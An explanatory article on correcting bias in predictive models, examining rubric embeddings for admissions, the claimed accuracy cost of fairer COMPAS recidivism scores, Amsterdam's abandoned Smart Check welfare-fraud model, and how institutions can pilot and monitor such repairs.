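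Here *d* is the increase in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the cues in an application are switched from female to male. If gender couldn't be inferred at all from the model's inputs, *d* would be zero and the model couldn't pass on the bias. In these embeddings *d* was 0.91, even though the researchers had left out the gender field. With *b* at 2.5, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points. A model trained on that label and used to admit the top 20 per cent would have admitted almost no women.

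The researchers then compared several fixes. One was redaction, which removes names, pronouns and other cues from a text before it becomes an embedding. A model could still tell a random man's redacted application from a random woman's 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing, so some of the label's bias could get past the redaction.

Another repair, orthogonalisation, removes whatever in the embedding correlates with gender. This pushes the admitted class towards the same mix of men and women as the applicants. If the women who apply are stronger on average, some of them lose places they had earned.

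Marginalisation averages the scores of an application's male and female versions, which guarantees that the model passes the correspondence test, but it still did badly here. Even without any added bias, the embedding model scored female versions slightly higher, probably because it used gender as a proxy for qualifications that the embeddings captured poorly. The officers' scores showed no significant gender gap once the researchers adjusted for qualifications. Averaging the two versions therefore corrected a bias that the officers didn't have, and qualified women lost places as a result.

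Isley and colleagues propose the rubric embedding. They built it from only the information that admissions staff considered relevant, instead of removing suspect information. Working with the staff, they drew up 396 measures of things like coursework, grades and work experience, and had a language model score every application on each one. Models trained on these scores had almost no gender bias at any value of *b*. They also admitted the highest-scoring and most gender-balanced classes of all the methods, although they did not always come first on earlier grades and test results.

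The models with more information predicted the biased label better and the true scores worse, which is possible under Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem about extra inputs. A developer who chose between the models by accuracy on the label would have picked the wrong one.

The test favoured rubrics in two ways. The "true" scores came from admissions officers, and the rubric lists what those officers look for. The added bias also depended only on gender, so a model that couldn't detect gender couldn't learn the bias. When the researchers instead rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the rubric model still passed the correspondence test. But the quality of the class fell as the reward grew, because the rubric recorded people's subjects. A rubric stops a model from using irrelevant facts, but a model trained on biased labels can still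 give relevant facts the wrong weight. Writing a rubric also takes a lot of expert time, and Isley and colleagues have tried the method on only one programme.

### What does a fairer COMPAS cost?

Isley and colleagues could measure the loss from each repair because they had set the ground truth themselves. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai address the same question for recidivism tools, where nobody knows the ground truth. They argue that a standard model makes racial bias worse, and that the accuracy lost by correcting the model is mostly an illusion.

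For the first claim, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a common type of model, on 60,789 COMPAS scores. They measured the racial gap in the data and in the model's predictions with a ratio that equals 1 when the groups are equal. The ratio was 0.4821 in the data and 0.3755 in the predictions, a drop of 10.66 percentage points.

The article is inconsistent about what this ratio measures. It defines "positive" as high risk and the ratio as the positive rate for Black people divided by the rate for everyone else. By that definition, 0.48 would mean that Black people were rated high-risk about half as often as others, the opposite of the finding. Elsewhere, the article describes the ratio as a comparison of favourable outcomes. Counts in the appendix suggest that it is the high-risk rate for others divided by the rate for Black people. In those counts, which come from a second dataset,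 the standard model rated 13.2 per cent of others and 35.1 per cent of Black people high-risk, which gives 0.37.

The article also attributes 20.58 per cent of the model's bias to the model and the rest to the data. But 20.58 per cent is the 10.66 points divided by the gap in the *data* (1 − 0.4821). Dividing the 10.66 points by the gap in the model's predictions (1 − 0.3755) puts the model's share at 17 per cent.

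A bigger difficulty is that, according to the appendix, the regression's label was COMPAS's own score, sorted into high and low. The 10.66 points therefore show that an imitation of COMPAS was more unequal than COMPAS, but not how much COMPAS added to the bias in arrests. Some of the increase may also have come from turning probabilities into a yes or no.

For the second claim, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted the model until it rated almost equal shares of Black people and others high-risk. Its accuracy fell from 76.0 to 52.5 per cent for Black people, a relative loss of 30.93 per cent, and from 81.9 to 78.2 per cent for others, a relative loss of 4.51 per cent. They then used the second dataset to check both models against recorded reoffending. The article's tables treat low risk as the positive class, so a "false positive" there is someone who reoffended after a low-risk rating, which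 most studies would call a false negative. The table below avoids both terms.

| | Standard model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no recorded reoffending, rated high-risk | 63 of 359 | 2 of 359 |
| Black, recorded reoffending, rated low-risk | 107 of 262 | 250 of 262 |
| Others, no recorded reoffending, rated high-risk | 27 of 444 | 1 of 444 |
| Others, recorded reoffending, rated low-risk | 124 of 179 | 171 of 179 |

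The adjusted model reached near-equality by rating almost everybody low-risk. It rated only 23 of 1,244 people high-risk. Of the 441 people with recorded reoffending, it rated 20 high-risk, compared with 210 for the standard model.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these losses are measured against biased arrest records. Courts want to know who will commit a violent crime, but the records show whom the police arrested, often for something minor. If arrests exaggerate the risk from Black people, a model that agrees less with arrest records may be closer to the truth. This argument is sound but limited, and it applies to any repair for a distorted label, including switching the hospital's risk score from cost to health.

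It does not show that the adjustment does little harm, however. Without a measure of offending, the true harm is unknown and could be larger or smaller than the records suggest. Uneven policing affects which offenders get caught, but it doesn't make those people innocent. The 190 extra misses would be harmless only if all those arrests were wrongful or for conduct that a court would overlook, and the article doesn't break them down by type of offence. The adjusted model would also miss most reoffenders whom the police never caught. The 30.93 per cent loss has a different weakness. It seems to measure agreement with COMPAS's scores, so the argument about arrests applies to it only indirectly.

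The size of the loss also depends on the kind of equality the developer asks for. When the researchers aimed for equal error rates instead, accuracy fell from 73.8 to 69.2 per cent for Black people and rose from 80.4 to 81.7 per cent for others. But equalising error rates on one label didn't equalise them on another, recorded reoffending. Among people with no recorded reoffending, the model still rated 7.5 per cent of Black people and 2.7 per cent of others as high-risk.

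The article finds a similar pattern in an earlier mortgage study by Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai, whose model learned from lenders' past decisions. A fairness method cut the gap in approval rates from 17.40 to 1.46 percentage points and raised approvals of Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494. The false positive rate rose by 362 per cent. A false positive here is an applicant the model approved but the lender had refused, so the increase shows that the model disagreed with the lenders more often, not that the new borrowers would default.

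### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam tried a repair on live cases and published enough for outsiders to follow what happened. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and more than half found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real problems. It also wanted to avoid a repeat of the national scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud.

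Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The analysis behind it is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on its confidential data.

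Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Each training case was labelled by whether the application had deserved investigation, a judgement the city admitted was partly subjective. Over half of the cases were labelled as deserving it, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

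The city judged fairness by the share of everyone in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

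Other measures gave different answers for the same model.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among people whose application was fine | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Application was fine, among people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row points the other way, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

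The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the model's pattern, so the model had not simply copied their bias.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the gap by nationality. Suppose investigators found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. Counting each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25 gives both groups 50 problem cases. The opposite adjustment to the remaining applicants gives both groups 50 clean cases, so on average the model no longer learns a link between nationality and problems.

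This repair makes sense if investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants. But the caseworkers' pattern suggests another possible cause. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds, they would have had stronger reasons to suspect the non-Dutch applicants they sent. A model trained on those cases would then overestimate the risk of other non-Dutch applicants, as in the reversal that Rambachan and Roth described. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the city needed results from a random sample of applications more than it needed new weights.

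On the test data the reweighting seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in the city's tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the table's last measure grew, as did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling the first of these trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. The theorems prove only that the measures can't all be equal when the groups' base rates differ, and a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once.

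Reweighting also has unpredictable results. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023) tested it with several types of model on income data and the COMPAS data. How much it helped depended on the type of model and the group characteristic.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, this time with consequences for the applicants. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had returned in the opposite direction. Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men.

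The model probably flagged too many applicants because it was trained on data in which problems were far more common than among ordinary applicants, which made its threshold too low. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent relative difference would be about 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.6 points.

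The accounts also disagree about the comparison group. According to the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no comparison group.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. But the team couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating, and Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs for the city, stopped the pilot at the end of November 2023. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

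### Withdrawing the tool

Stopping the pilot sent applicants back to the caseworkers, whose screening the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the choice "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

Withdrawal was probably still right here. The pilot model wrongly flagged the same groups that caseworkers did and led to more investigations without raising the share that found problems, so applicants lost little from its withdrawal. The choice is harder when a tool is biased but less so than the people it replaced. Allegheny County's call screeners had a narrower racial gap with their risk score than without it, so removing the score might widen the gap again.

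If a tool learned its bias from an institution's past decisions, withdrawing the tool returns decisions to the source of that bias. Human bias is also harder to find than a tool's. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research showing that implicit bias can do the most damage in unstructured decisions, where people have no fixed criteria and may not know their own reasons. An institution that withdraws a tool should therefore keep recording decisions by group and rechecking a sample of them, as Amsterdam did when it tested its caseworkers.

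Some objections to a tool don't depend on how it compares with people. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, argued in 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Its members also thought the old process discriminated. Showing that the model was no worse than a caseworker would not have answered their objection.

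### Checking a repair

Before changing anything, the institution should write down what it expects to happen. Suppose Dana's bank believes the collections label causes much of its 25-point gap in flags, and plans to predict missed payments instead. After retraining the model on old records, it forecasts that the gap in flags will fall to 15 points, that the gap in refusals will fall by a similar amount, and that the default rate among borrowers will stay the same. If the gap in flags then falls but the gap in refusals doesn't, the bank should look at its loan officers. If neither falls, the label was probably not the main cause, or current applicants differ from past ones.

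The forecast should cover groups the repair isn't meant to help, since Amsterdam's reweighting made things worse for parents. It should also include more than one measure of fairness, because the chosen measure can improve while another gets worse.

The next step is a pilot in which the new model scores current applications without affecting the decisions on them. This would reveal a badly set threshold within weeks and harm nobody. The bank can then use the new model for a random half of applications and the old one for the rest, which gives it the comparison that Amsterdam may have lacked.

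The pilot must be large enough to detect the change the bank hopes for. If the model wrongly flags about 15 per cent of people, 800 applicants in each group give a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points on the gap between the groups' rates of wrong flags. With 5,000 in each group, the margin is 1.4 points.

The bank then needs to judge the result by an outcome it did not use in training. A model trained on missed payments will tend to look good when judged by missed payments, even if some branches record them more strictly than others. The bank could have one central team follow up a random sample of borrowers from every branch in the same way, and lend to a small random sample of people the model would refuse. A welfare office could ask investigators to recheck a random sample of applications, including ones the model passed, without telling them the score or the applicant's nationality.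 Rechecking only the flagged applications would show who was wrongly flagged but not which problems the model missed.

Monitoring has to continue after the pilot, because applicants change, staff start to trust or ignore the scores, and vendors update their models. For each group, the bank should track the scores, the recommendations, the final decisions and the independently measured outcome. It should also decide beforehand how large a gap would make it stop using the model, so that nobody argues about the limit after seeing the results.

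Many institutions don't record group membership, and privacy law may limit what they can collect. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested a method that works without group data, on a risk profile that the Netherlands used from 2012 to 2023 to check students' grants. The method sorts people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for clusters that the profile treats differently. The cluster with the highest measured bias contained more students in vocational education, more who lived near their parents, and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. The researchers still needed data on migration background to find out whether such clusters matched disadvantaged groups, so an institution using this method should plan to collect group data for at least a sample.

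The institution should also correct its public claims once it has the results. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still says that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.
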